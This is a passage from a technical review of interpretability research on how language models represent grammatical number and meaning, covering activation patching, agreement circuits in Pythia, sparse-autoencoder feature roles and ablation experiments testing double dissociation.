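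To test a feature, they copied its value from one sentence of a pair into the other and measured the effect on the next verb. This technique is known as activation patching. The measure, B, is the model's preference for singular verbs over plural ones, combined over 367 verb pairs. A single pair such as "is" and "are" would have been risky, because a feature could favour "is" for reasons of tense. The effect of making a plural sentence singular is

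strength = (B_patched − B_plural) / (B_singular − B_plural)

If B is −2 for the plural sentence and 2 for the singular one, a strength of 0.64 means patching one feature moves B from −2 to 0.56. The same calculation in reverse gives the strength for changing singular to plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The table gives both strengths for the leading number feature in each model, with plural to singular first.

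| Model | "The dogs that the woman sees …" | "The dogs in the park …" | "The woman that the dogs …" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These are large effects for single features at the start of the model. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural works better than adding it. Nearly all the number features in the embeddings activated strongly on plural nouns and weakly on singular ones, with one exception in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, an arrangement linguists call privative. Singular features are also scarce in Llama, but removing the plural does not work better than adding it there.

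Feature counts can miss a grammatical value that a model represents as a default. Someone who searched these dictionaries for a "singular noun" feature would find almost nothing, and an ablation study would have nothing to remove, although the models handle singular subjects well.

The plural features in Pythia-70m also respond to meaning. One responds most strongly to people and organisations ("women", "farmers", "companies"), another mostly to objects ("lamps", "screws", "batteries"), and a third to art, learning and religion ("poems", "saints", "scholars"). Like the hypothetical feature for plural medical words, they are neither purely semantic nor purely grammatical, but they still help determine the verb form. Gemma and Llama each have one number feature that dominates in all three constructions, so combining topic and number in one feature may be typical of small models.

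Eight embedding features had a strength of at least 0.2 on the first construction in Pythia-70m. A strength of 1 would be a complete change from plural to singular, but the eight strengths add up to 3.6, so they cannot all be separate shares of one signal. Many of the directions overlap, so patching one feature probably changes the others too. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found bundles of number features with almost identical effects later in the model, including two on plural nouns and two that promote plural verbs. They suspect these bundles are cases of feature splitting.

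Information about whether a noun is singular or plural reaches the verb prediction by two routes. On the direct route, attention copies it from the noun to the last token. Patching one plural-noun feature to the value it has for a singular noun moved a plural-verb feature at the end of the phrase 75% of the way to its own singular-noun value. The second route passes through the token right after the noun, such as "that". Plural nouns influence the choice of verb mostly by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default, and less by promoting plural verbs.

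The second route also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the main subject is plural, a plural-verb feature appears on every token of the clause that follows it. In "The boys that the mother …", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature from "boys" is still active. Removing it from the last token strengthened the preference for a singular verb. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the feature accounts for an error that the model makes without any intervention.

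Another feature shows why steering alone is weaker evidence of what a feature normally does. Setting it to a high value at the end of "The dog that the woman sees" strongly promoted plural verbs. But in normal operation its value followed the grammatical number of "woman", not "dog", so the model does not use it for agreement with the main subject.

An attention head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier token to determine which tokens' "value" vectors to copy. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find query and key features that mark a noun as the subject. But when they removed features from the query of an important head, only 11.0% of them weakened the transfer of grammatical number by more than half, compared with 11.6% of random directions, so the SAE had found nothing useful there. This gap is serious because picking out the right noun is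 the part of agreement that requires sentence structure. The features they did find show how the model transfers number after it has found the subject.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) traced the same computation in Pythia-1b using individual MLP neurons and attention heads instead of an SAE. The model has 16 layers, numbered from 0, each with eight heads and 8,192 MLP neurons. The test sentences followed the pattern of "The key to the cabinet".

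They defined the agreement gap G as the average difference in log-probability between the right verb and the wrong one. A set of components is necessary if replacing its activity with an average closes the gap, and sufficient if copying its activity from the sentence with the opposite subject reverses it:

Necessity = (G − G_average) / G

Sufficiency = (G − G_copied) / (G − G_opposite)

Here G_opposite is the gap when the model reads the opposite sentence but the original verb still counts as correct. The gap was 3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for the opposite ones. Replacing the final circuit's activity with its average reduced the gap to 0.76, so the circuit is 78% necessary by this measure. Copying in the circuit's activity from the opposite sentences changed the gap to −2.29, which is 83% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48.

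| Components | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs on the route, plus the head | 83% | 88% |
| 18 neurons, plus the head | 78% | 83% |
| The head alone | 67% | 68% |
| One dimension of the head's values | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

The circuit contains about one in 6,000 of the neurons on the route. Ten of its neurons, in layers 1 to 12, act on the subject noun. Attention head 7 in layer 13 carries the signal for grammatical number to the end of the phrase, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 influence the verb. This signal occupies a single dimension of what the head copies.

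The ten subject neurons detect plural nouns. Their average activity was between 1.0 and 3.6 on plural nouns and close to zero on singular nouns, verbs, adjectives and function words. This fits the idea of a marked plural, and was found with a different method in a larger model. At the verb, some neurons are active after plural subjects and others after singular ones. Five of the eight verb neurons push the model towards the wrong verb, and setting all five to their average activity widened the gap between the correct and wrong verbs by 25%. Yao and colleagues keep these five in the circuit because they are part of what the model does, even though they make it worse at agreement.

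The plural detectors are consistent with the earlier evidence that neurons are often mixed. Yao and colleagues tested them on single words after "The", so neurons that are useful for grammar could also be active on code or Korean text.

Patching every neuron would take too long, so Yao and colleagues ranked most of their candidates with Relevance Patching. The method multiplies each neuron's activity by the gradient of the agreement gap, but treats the model's nonlinear steps as constants when calculating that gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *RelP* because ordinary gradients can be badly misleading. On a task about who receives an object, ordinary gradients for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of actual patching, compared with 0.956 for Relevance Patching. Ordinary gradients also missed important number features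 in Gemma and Llama, which Solinsky and Pakhomov found only by testing every embedding feature directly.

The circuit also works well on sentences other than those used to find it. On natural sentences from Wikipedia, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient, and it was about as effective with relative clauses, new nouns and new verbs. But adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut its sufficiency to 42%. The neurons at the end may depend partly on the kind of word that comes last. Yao and colleagues chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand, and they do not claim the circuit is complete.

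Some of the missing signal takes an indirect route similar to the one in Pythia-70m. The head in layer 13 reads number mainly from the subject, and about half as much from the preposition right after it. In both models, the word after the noun stores a copy of the noun's number. A plural feature active on "to" or "that" would look very odd to a judge who saw only the word.

Nine of the ten subject neurons are in layers 5 to 12, or 31% to 75% of the depth. The model therefore processes grammatical number throughout the middle layers, where later neurons reinforce it. It transfers the number to the verb afterwards, at 81% of the depth. Across ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, the leading head was at 83% of the depth on average.

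Those runs also show that the components responsible for agreement can change during training while accuracy stays about the same. Pythia-1b got 99% of the test pairs right after about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. At that point, it took about 555 subject neurons to account for half of the effect, and two heads in layer 15 did most of the copying. By the end of training, 31 neurons were enough and the head in layer 13 had taken over the copying, but accuracy had hardly changed. None of the Pythia-410m runs kept the same three leading heads from step 2,000 to the end.

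### Finding an opposite in three languages

The closest counterpart for a semantic computation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They extracted the features with a network similar to an SAE but trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, so each feature represents a step in the processing as well as a pattern in the activations.

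The core of the computation was the same in English, French and Chinese. Shared features represented smallness and the request for an opposite, and together they activated shared features for largeness. Language-specific features tracked the language of the prompt at the input and turned largeness into "large", "grand" or the Chinese word at the output. English was somewhat privileged, because the shared features were linked more directly to English output words.

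Lindsey and colleagues then changed one part at a time. Replacing the features for opposites with features for synonyms gave a word like "little" in each language. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat gave a word for "cold", and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The operation, the concept and the language can therefore be changed separately in this task, and each has a different role in the model's computation.

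That is close to the strongest level of evidence, but the features' jobs do not divide into meaning and grammar. A language feature controls vocabulary, spelling and grammar together, and the answer is a single word with almost no sentence structure. The three prompts also have similar structures, so the case does not show whether the shared features would still be active if the grammatical form changed. As in the agreement studies, the account of attention is incomplete, because the features for opposites act partly by changing where the model attends, which the method did not explain.

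Features shared across languages can be grammatical as well as semantic. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an example at the output of Pythia-70m. Their main plural-verb feature promotes "are" and "have", but also the Portuguese "são" and French "sont" (both "they are") and the Italian "hanno" ("they have"). Three foreign words are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the shared features for number and gender that Brinkmann and colleagues found in larger models.

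### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Tracing a circuit can take months and covers one task. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose a method that covers a whole dictionary and needs no text at all. An SAE feature has a direction wᵢ that it reads from the residual stream and a direction dᵢ that it writes. Comparing these with the vectors the model uses for its vocabulary gives two scores for every token t:

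input score = wᵢ · e_t

output score = norm(dᵢ) · u_t

Here e_t is the token's embedding, u_t is its column in the unembedding matrix, and "norm" is the scaling the model applies before its final step. A high input score means the token tends to activate the feature. A high output score means the feature makes the token more likely to come next.

Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its highest-scoring tokens form a coherent group. The ten leading tokens must be spelled alike and have similar embeddings, and the scores of the top 100 must be concentrated on a few tokens. This definition has little to do with the one in this report, under which a feature is semantic if it persists when the wording changes. Their published examples from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B include a feature for "freezer", "ice" and "cold", which is probably semantic under both definitions. They also include one for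 "your" and "yours", which is at least partly grammatical, and one for "ex", "Ex" and "EX", which is a surface feature.

The opposite mismatch must also occur. A topic feature for medicine that slightly boosts thousands of different words would count as non-semantic. The plural-verb feature in Pythia-70m might too, since "are", "have" and "seem" are not spelled alike. "Token-coherent" would be a better name for the group.

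By this standard, an average of 24% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% of those in Gemma-2-9B are semantic on the output side. These figures depend on the three cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the medians of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so that half of that layer's features pass each test. The share passing all three would be an eighth if the tests were independent and half if they were identical, so one would expect moderately related tests to give something near a quarter. The differences between layers are more informative, because the order of the layers stayed almost the same when Liu and Deng moved the cut-offs.

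In both Gemma models, the output-side share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer, while the input-side share starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the layers. The models differ because Gemma uses the same vocabulary vectors for input and output, so a feature that merely detects "ice" also seems to predict "ice". Llama uses separate vectors, which makes it possible to distinguish detection from prediction. Some of the quarter of Gemma features classed as output-side, especially those in the early layers, are therefore likely to be detectors.

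Liu and Deng used an ablation to confirm that the weights predict real effects. They removed token-coherent features on the text that activated them most and measured the change in the score of each feature's leading token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features that were active at the same position and wrote vectors of the same length. This result supports the claim about output tokens, but it would hold equally for "your", "ex" and "ice".

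The same approach shows how a feature might influence attention in the next layer. Passing the directions that features i and j write through a head's query and key matrices gives

s_ij = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d_head

where d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. A high value means that a token with feature i would look for tokens with feature j. Liu and Deng added up each feature's ten highest scores in every head. In Gemma, "non-semantic" features scored higher in most layers, particularly among the most extreme features, though the two groups overlapped a great deal. Llama had the same pattern from layer 11 onwards. In its early layers the order could reverse, so that features tied to input tokens had the higher scores.

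Features closely tied to output words thus tend to play a smaller part in directing attention. The "non-semantic" group contains topics, sentence patterns and everything else without a clear list of tokens, so this result is not a contrast between meaning and grammar. The measure also leaves out the values that attention heads copy. Both agreement circuits carry number in those values, so a number feature could have a low score and still be essential for agreement.

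### Features that detect and features that drive

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which push the model towards particular tokens. They begin with the 20 tokens that each feature most promotes according to its weights. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on one of those tokens.

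For the output score, they raise the feature's activity strongly on the neutral phrase "In my experience," and look at whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest:

P = (1 − r / |V|) p

S_out = P_after − P_before

Here r is the token's rank, |V| is the vocabulary size and p is the token's probability. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracketed term is almost 1, so the score is roughly the gain in probability.

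Two features from Gemma-2-2B show the difference. A layer 8 feature that is active on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues steered with it at high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at moderate strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. A judge would probably label both features semantic, but only steering with the second made the model write about the feature's topic.

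Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third mostly showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that follow the word they detect. For example, a feature in layer 3 is active on forms of "have", and steering with it produced "been".

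The distinction matters for steering. Wu and colleagues had found that SAE features steered poorly on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. On the same benchmark, Arad and colleagues raised the average score at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B from 0.29 to 0.55 by discarding features with low output scores. Feature selection may also have affected the earlier comparison of temporal and Matryoshka SAEs, since a dictionary whose chosen features had more influence on output would steer better regardless of what those features represented.

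### Role or content

The traced computations suggest that semantic and grammatical features can each be either input or output features, and so that dividing features into input and output doesn't replace dividing them into semantic and grammatical.

| | Detects | Carries or transforms | Drives the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Plural nouns | Number, copied to the verb position | Plural verbs |
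| Opposites | The idea of smallness | The request for an opposite | The word for "large" in one language |

A feature's role predicts its depth better than its content does. Detectors come early and drivers late in both Gemma and Llama, whereas studies that sorted features by content disagreed about the order. Guo and colleagues counted both prediction features and syntactic features in GPT-2 XL, and the share of prediction features changed far more with depth. Some of the apparent change from grammar to meaning could be a change from detecting words to producing them, since it is easy to call an early feature tied to "primary" shallow and a late feature that promotes "hair" semantic.

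A feature's role does not predict which other features it works with. The plural-noun and plural-verb features in Pythia-70m have opposite roles but are connected by grammatical number, and changing the first moves the second 75% of the way. A classification by role alone would group the plural-noun feature with a detector for "primary", which has no obvious bearing on whether the verb is "is" or "are". The double dissociation that Acevedo and colleagues found with their probes would also be hard to explain by role alone.

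None of these studies directly compares the two classifications. To do so, a study would classify the same features by content, using matched pairs, and by role, using the two scores, then check which classification better predicts the effect of removing each feature. The comparison would have to be done separately at each layer, because role is so closely related to depth that a comparison across the whole model would automatically favour role.

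Classifying features as input or output features is least informative in the middle layers. Features there tend to score low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, and Gemma's share of token-coherent features is also lowest there. The scores are low partly because both measures rely on lists of individual tokens, while a feature for a topic or a relative clause can be active on many different words and promote many others. The plural neurons in the middle of Pythia-1b would probably score low too, because they strengthen a signal that earlier layers have already detected and pass it to an attention head rather than to the output. The label "grammatical number" describes their contribution much better than "input" or "output".

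## What happens when one kind is removed

Tracing a computation shows what a few features contribute to one task. To find out whether semantic and grammatical features have separate functions in general, researchers have to disable one kind and test the model on both grammar and meaning.

### What a removal has to show

Double dissociation is an idea from the study of brain damage. If a patient can no longer recognise faces but still recognises objects, the brain may process the two separately, or faces may be harder to recognise. A second patient who can recognise faces but not objects rules out the explanation that faces are harder.

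The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose two invented models, A and B, each score 90% on both a test of grammar and a test of meaning. The table shows their scores after each removal.

| Removed | A, grammar | A, meaning | B, grammar | B, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Grammatical features | 60 | 85 | 60 | 85 |
| Semantic features | 86 | 62 | 58 | 84 |

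Removing the grammatical features harms grammar and largely spares meaning in both models. This result alone doesn't show that a model keeps the two separate, because removing the semantic features from model B has the same effect. Model B's grammar score is probably just sensitive to any damage. Only model A shows a double dissociation, in which removing the semantic features harms meaning and largely spares grammar.

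Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, measure this pattern with an index:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁, Δ₂) − max(δ₁, δ₂), 0)

Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the losses on the test that each removal should harm, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the losses on the test that it should spare. For model A, the smaller intended loss is 28 points and the larger unintended loss is 5, so the index is 0.23. For model B, the figures are 6 and 32, so the index is zero.

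The two removals should also do about the same overall damage. If a researcher removed only a tenth of A's semantic features, its meaning score might drop by just two points, and the model would wrongly appear to have no separate semantic features. To avoid this, the researcher can adjust the size of each removal until both raise the model's loss on ordinary text by the same amount. A different control, removing an equal number of random features, shows whether the chosen features matter more than others, but not whether the harm is specific to grammar or meaning.

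Finally, the tests have to measure the model's behavior, such as which verb it predicts, and not only what a probe can still decode.

### Readable structure and grammatical behaviour

Probe results are a poor guide to a model's behaviour. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover a sentence's parse tree, which shows which word depends on which. One probe used Hewitt and Manning's distance-based method. The researchers tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters and, for each model, used the layer where the probe worked best.

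The behavioural test was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. A pair might contrast "The keys to the cabinet are missing" with "The keys to the cabinet is missing". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Models whose syntax trees were easier to read with a probe did not reliably score higher on grammar. With Hewitt and Manning's probe, ten extra points of probe accuracy went with only 1.3 extra points on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, and the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With a probe that also predicted the direction of each dependency, there was no relationship.

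Probe accuracy significantly predicted performance on only one of BLiMP's 13 broad categories, anaphor agreement, which involves choices such as "himself" or "herself". Agarwal and colleagues are cautious even about that result, because a control probe they trained to recover similarities between words instead of sentence structure significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms, where it should have been irrelevant.

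To choose between "are" and "is", a model presumably needs the link between the verb and its subject. But when the probe and the model were compared on individual sentences, the probe's success at finding the relevant link often didn't match the model's success on the pair. In three of four difficult sets, both succeeded or both failed in only about 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Chance alone could produce such figures. If the probe and the model were each right 70% of the time, independently, their results would match in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²).

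Models may still use sentence structure despite these findings. Many of them did well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for a probe to predict, and they could use structure in a form that these probes don't detect. But the findings matter for any claim about the middle layers, where the probes typically worked best, because models may not rely on structure at the depth where it is easiest to read.

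Saha and colleagues found a similar gap in much smaller recurrent networks, which process an input step by step. They trained networks of 256 units to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The direction that best predicted the motion signal explained 77% of its variance, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Units that respond to grammatical errors

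Kryvosheieva et al. changed single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call units, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each set of sentence pairs in BLiMP, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for random units.

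Individual models varied widely around the average. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral-7B lost 12.72, but DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost only 0.76. Grammar in the DeepSeek model may be spread over directions that do not line up with single coordinates. Kryvosheieva et al. acknowledge that their method could miss such representations.

Setting units to zero can also cause damage unrelated to grammar. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that activity is seldom exactly zero in normal operation, and that a few outlier neurons are up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to find these outliers, and disturbing them harms the model in general. Hanna and colleagues were criticizing an earlier study, whose method Kryvosheieva et al. adapted.

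Two checks make the problem less serious here. Replacing the units' activity with its average, instead of zero, still did more harm than the same change to random units. Kryvosheieva et al. also relabelled grammatical sentences at random as "ungrammatical" and repeated the search on two halves of the data. The units found in the two halves overlapped by only 1%, compared with 63 to 95% for the real labels. If the method mainly found outliers, the same outliers should have turned up in both halves whatever the labels were.

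The main experiment measured only grammatical judgments. The drop is evidence that the removal harmed those judgments, but a model that had lost some of its general ability might show the same drop as one that had lost grammar alone.

The units also differ across grammatical phenomena. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 sets. Units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15 to 23%, but overlapped with units for other grammatical phenomena by only 6 to 8%.

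As a further control, Kryvosheieva et al. swapped nouns or verbs for others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The researchers conclude that the agreement units mainly track syntax, because 13% is below the overlap between different kinds of agreement. But 13% is also well above the overlap between agreement units and units for other grammatical phenomena.

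### A small group of neurons for grammar

The best neuron-level evidence for a double dissociation comes from Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They studied what happens when a neuron's value is negative before the network applies its nonlinear function. Most current models use smoother functions than ReLU, such as SiLU:

SiLU(x) = x · σ(x)

Values of −1 and −4 both become 0 under ReLU, but under SiLU they become −0.27 and −0.07. A SiLU neuron's output can therefore differ between two tokens even when its input is negative for both. Anyone who looks only at a neuron's strongest positive activations would miss this.

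Kong and colleagues focused on Wasserstein neurons, named after the distance measure that identifies them. Across many tokens, the values of these neurons are distributed very differently from a bell curve. They also give very different values to tokens whose vectors are similar. For example, one in Pythia-1.4b separates "for" from "the". In eight of the ten pairs of tokens that this neuron separated most strongly, both values were negative.

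In three larger models, the researchers took the 1% of neurons in each layer whose values were distributed least like a bell curve and set only their negative values to zero. As a control, they did the same to the neurons whose values were distributed most like a bell curve, increasing the number until the model predicted ordinary text about as badly as it did after the first change. This took 20 to 50% of the neurons in each layer.

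The BLiMP and TSE benchmarks test grammar. TSE has about 350,000 sentence pairs covering subject–verb agreement, reflexive pronouns and words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context. Eight other benchmarks test science, common sense, reading and truthfulness. The table gives the changes in percentage points. The average change for the eight benchmarks is calculated from the published scores.

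| Model | Neurons changed | BLiMP | TSE | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bottom 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Top 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Bottom 50% | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Top 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | Bottom 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, changing the top 1% lowers TSE accuracy to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while changing the control group lowers scores on the other tests more than changing the top 1% does. In Qwen, the pattern is weak because both changes lower scores on the other tests by about the same amount.

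The result also depends heavily on TSE. On BLiMP, which covers more of grammar than TSE, Llama lost 3.7 points after the change to the top 1%, about the same as its average loss on the eight non-grammar tests.

Kong and colleagues describe a double dissociation between syntax and other capabilities, which is different from one between grammar and meaning. The tests of other capabilities require knowledge and reasoning as well as an understanding of word meanings. The control neurons were chosen because they were unlike Wasserstein neurons, not because they respond to meaning. The experiment identifies a small group of neurons that grammar depends on unusually heavily, but no equivalent group for meaning.

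The line between grammar and meaning is hard to draw here too. In Llama, changing the top neurons in only the first four layers raised the error rate on words like "ever" by 20 percentage points, one of the largest effects in the study. Agarwal and colleagues list these words among the semantic phenomena in BLiMP, but note that using them correctly also requires knowledge of sentence structure.

Compared with the control, changing the top neurons in Llama made determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles harder to predict, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. This is consistent with the neurons having a role in grammar, but it could also reflect a distinction between function words and content words.

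Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and changed one group at a time. Changing the early groups had the largest effect on both grammar benchmarks, and changing the later groups had a much weaker effect. Damage to an early layer passes through every later one, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that grammar depends on specialised neurons mainly in the middle layers.

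Two other experiments suggest that models use the negative values. In Pythia-1.4b, the same intervention did more harm to grammar at later stages of training, as the neurons' values moved further from a bell curve. The control groups showed little or no such trend. In the second experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the negative outputs of the top 2% of neurons without changing their size. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.5 to 2,277. This shows that the model needs the information in the sign, but damage on that scale is far too broad to be specific to grammar.

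### Circuits for formal and functional tasks

Removing neurons shows what a model needs for a task, but not what is enough to perform it. Hanna and colleagues therefore searched for whole circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each model as a network of connected attention heads and MLPs. To test a set of connections, they replaced the activity on all the other connections with activity from a different input. A circuit was the smallest set of the most important connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance on the task. The intact model's performance counts as 100%, and its performance when every connection carries the other input's activity counts as 0%.

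The study covered ten tasks, five formal and five functional. Formal tasks require knowledge of the language itself, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Functional tasks require using language to recall facts, reason or keep track of a situation, such as naming the capital of France. The distinction comes from a neuroscience theory that a network of brain regions responds to language but not to mathematics or general reasoning.

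The distinction between formal and functional tasks is different from the one between grammar and meaning. Completing "Roses are a type of" with "flower" counts as a formal task because it depends on word meaning. According to the theory behind the distinction, the brain's language network responds to both syntax and word meaning, so a clean split between formal and functional circuits would not show that semantic and grammatical features are separate.

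Hanna and colleagues first measured how many connections the circuits shared, using the same index that the Serbian study used for sets of features. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional one. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.15 means that each shares about 26% of its connections with the other, and 0.11 means about 20%. Nearly all the overlaps were greater than chance, but the formal tasks did not rely on one common network.

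A difference in size between two circuits also lowers the index. The circuit for subject–verb agreement used 0.71% of a model's connections on average, while the one for remembering the colours of objects used 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the index would be only about 0.24.

Running one task's circuit on another task gave clearer signs of a division. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional tasks, and functional circuits performed other functional tasks better than formal ones. Two circuits that share few connections can still perform each other's tasks if the shared connections are important enough. In the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues traced, for instance, a single attention head accounted for about two-thirds of the effect.

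This comparison tests whether a circuit is sufficient for another task, not what the model loses without it. It also provides little evidence about grammar and meaning within the formal group, because only one of that group's five tasks is about word meaning.

### Separating subspaces

Saha and colleagues argue that searching for specialised neurons can miss a real division between meaning and grammar in the model. Suppose two neurons have activities m + g and m − g, where m stands for meaning and g for grammar. Neither neuron is specialised, so removing either one damages both kinds of information. But the sum of the two activities depends only on m and the difference depends only on g, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates meaning from grammar.

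A rotation cannot always separate meaning from grammar. If the two activities are m + g and g, the directions for meaning and grammar are 45 degrees apart, so no pair of perpendicular axes can isolate both. Subtracting the second activity from the first recovers m, but this skews the space rather than rotating it.

These examples correspond to three levels of separation, which Saha and colleagues test by multiplying a model's vector h by a matrix Q:

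Qh = [z_semantic, z_syntactic, z_residual]

At the permutation level, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each neuron must belong to one block. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the space. At the invertible level, it can also stretch and skew the space within limits. The residual block holds everything that isn't in the other blocks.

For language models, Q was trained on about 3,900 sentences from a corpus of paraphrases. Each sentence had a paraphrase and a structural twin written by Gemini. The contrastive loss is like the one for temporal SAEs, but the pairs are chosen by meaning or structure instead of by position in the text. In the semantic block, the loss makes a sentence's representation more similar to its paraphrase's than to those of other sentences. In the syntactic block, it does the same with the twin.

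Saha and colleagues then tested the blocks on 627 new sentences. In one search, the model's vectors had to identify a sentence's paraphrase among 70 structural twins. In the other, they had to identify a twin among 70 paraphrases. The score for syntax is

S = (a − b) / a

where a is how often the syntactic block finds the twin and b is how often the semantic block finds it. The score is 1 if only the syntactic block can do it and 0 if both do equally well. The score for meaning works the same way with the roles reversed. The results for Pythia-410M, counting only the closest match, were as follows.

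| Transformation | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Reordering the neurons separates syntax from meaning poorly, but rotating the space does much better. Letting the space stretch and skew as well adds little in this model, so the two subspaces may be close to perpendicular, as Acevedo and colleagues found for their averages. In GPT-2 XL, reordering the neurons produced no separation, while the invertible transformation, which allows stretching and skewing, scored 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for meaning.

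The invertible transformation in Pythia-410M separates meaning from structure unevenly. Searching with the semantic block finds the twin only about 6% as often as searching with the syntactic block, but searching with the syntactic block still finds the paraphrase about a third as often as searching with the semantic block. More meaning remains in the syntactic block than structure in the semantic block, which is consistent with the asymmetry under sentence averaging.

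Shared words could also explain much of the result. Two of the published structural twins are "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting". Both contain "through", "their" and "when". Saha and colleagues report very little overlap between twins, but they count a token only if it appears at the same position in both sentences. If "blowholes" takes more tokens than "songs", the shared words after it no longer line up and aren't counted.

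The researchers also average each sentence's vectors over all its tokens, so the shared function words contribute wherever they occur. They acknowledge that paraphrases tend to share content words, and nearly all their examples about libraries mention books. A transformation that only separated function words from content words could therefore do well on both searches.

The language experiment does not measure behaviour either. Saha and colleagues describe its result as a dissociation under ablation, but they transform vectors the language model has already produced and compare distances, rather than removing anything while the model is running. They call behavioural tests a natural next step. The evidence therefore supports the view that semantic and grammatical features can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately.

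For the recurrent networks that judged motion and colour, they did remove subspaces during processing.

| Removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Residual | 72% | 72% |

These averages give a double dissociation index of about 0.28. Random transformations that stretched the space equally scored below 0.001, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored about 0.01. The method can therefore find a division that the network uses, and its flexibility alone does not create one. The residual contributes to both judgments, so they can depend on shared information even when they are well separated.

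The shuffled-label tests used recurrent networks and an image model, neither of which had to process words that appear in both members of a pair. These controls therefore do not settle the question for language models.

Both kinds of selectivity remained strong at every layer of GPT-2 XL, which Saha and colleagues take as evidence that meaning and grammar are separate throughout the model. This counts against the idea that they separate mainly in the middle layers. But the earliest layers can do little to combine words into a sentence structure, so good retrieval there may be another sign that retrieval depends largely on shared words.

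### What the results show at each level

The interventions support different conclusions depending on what the researchers changed.

| Study | Level | Effects in both directions | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvosheieva et al. | Single coordinates | Not tested | Yes |
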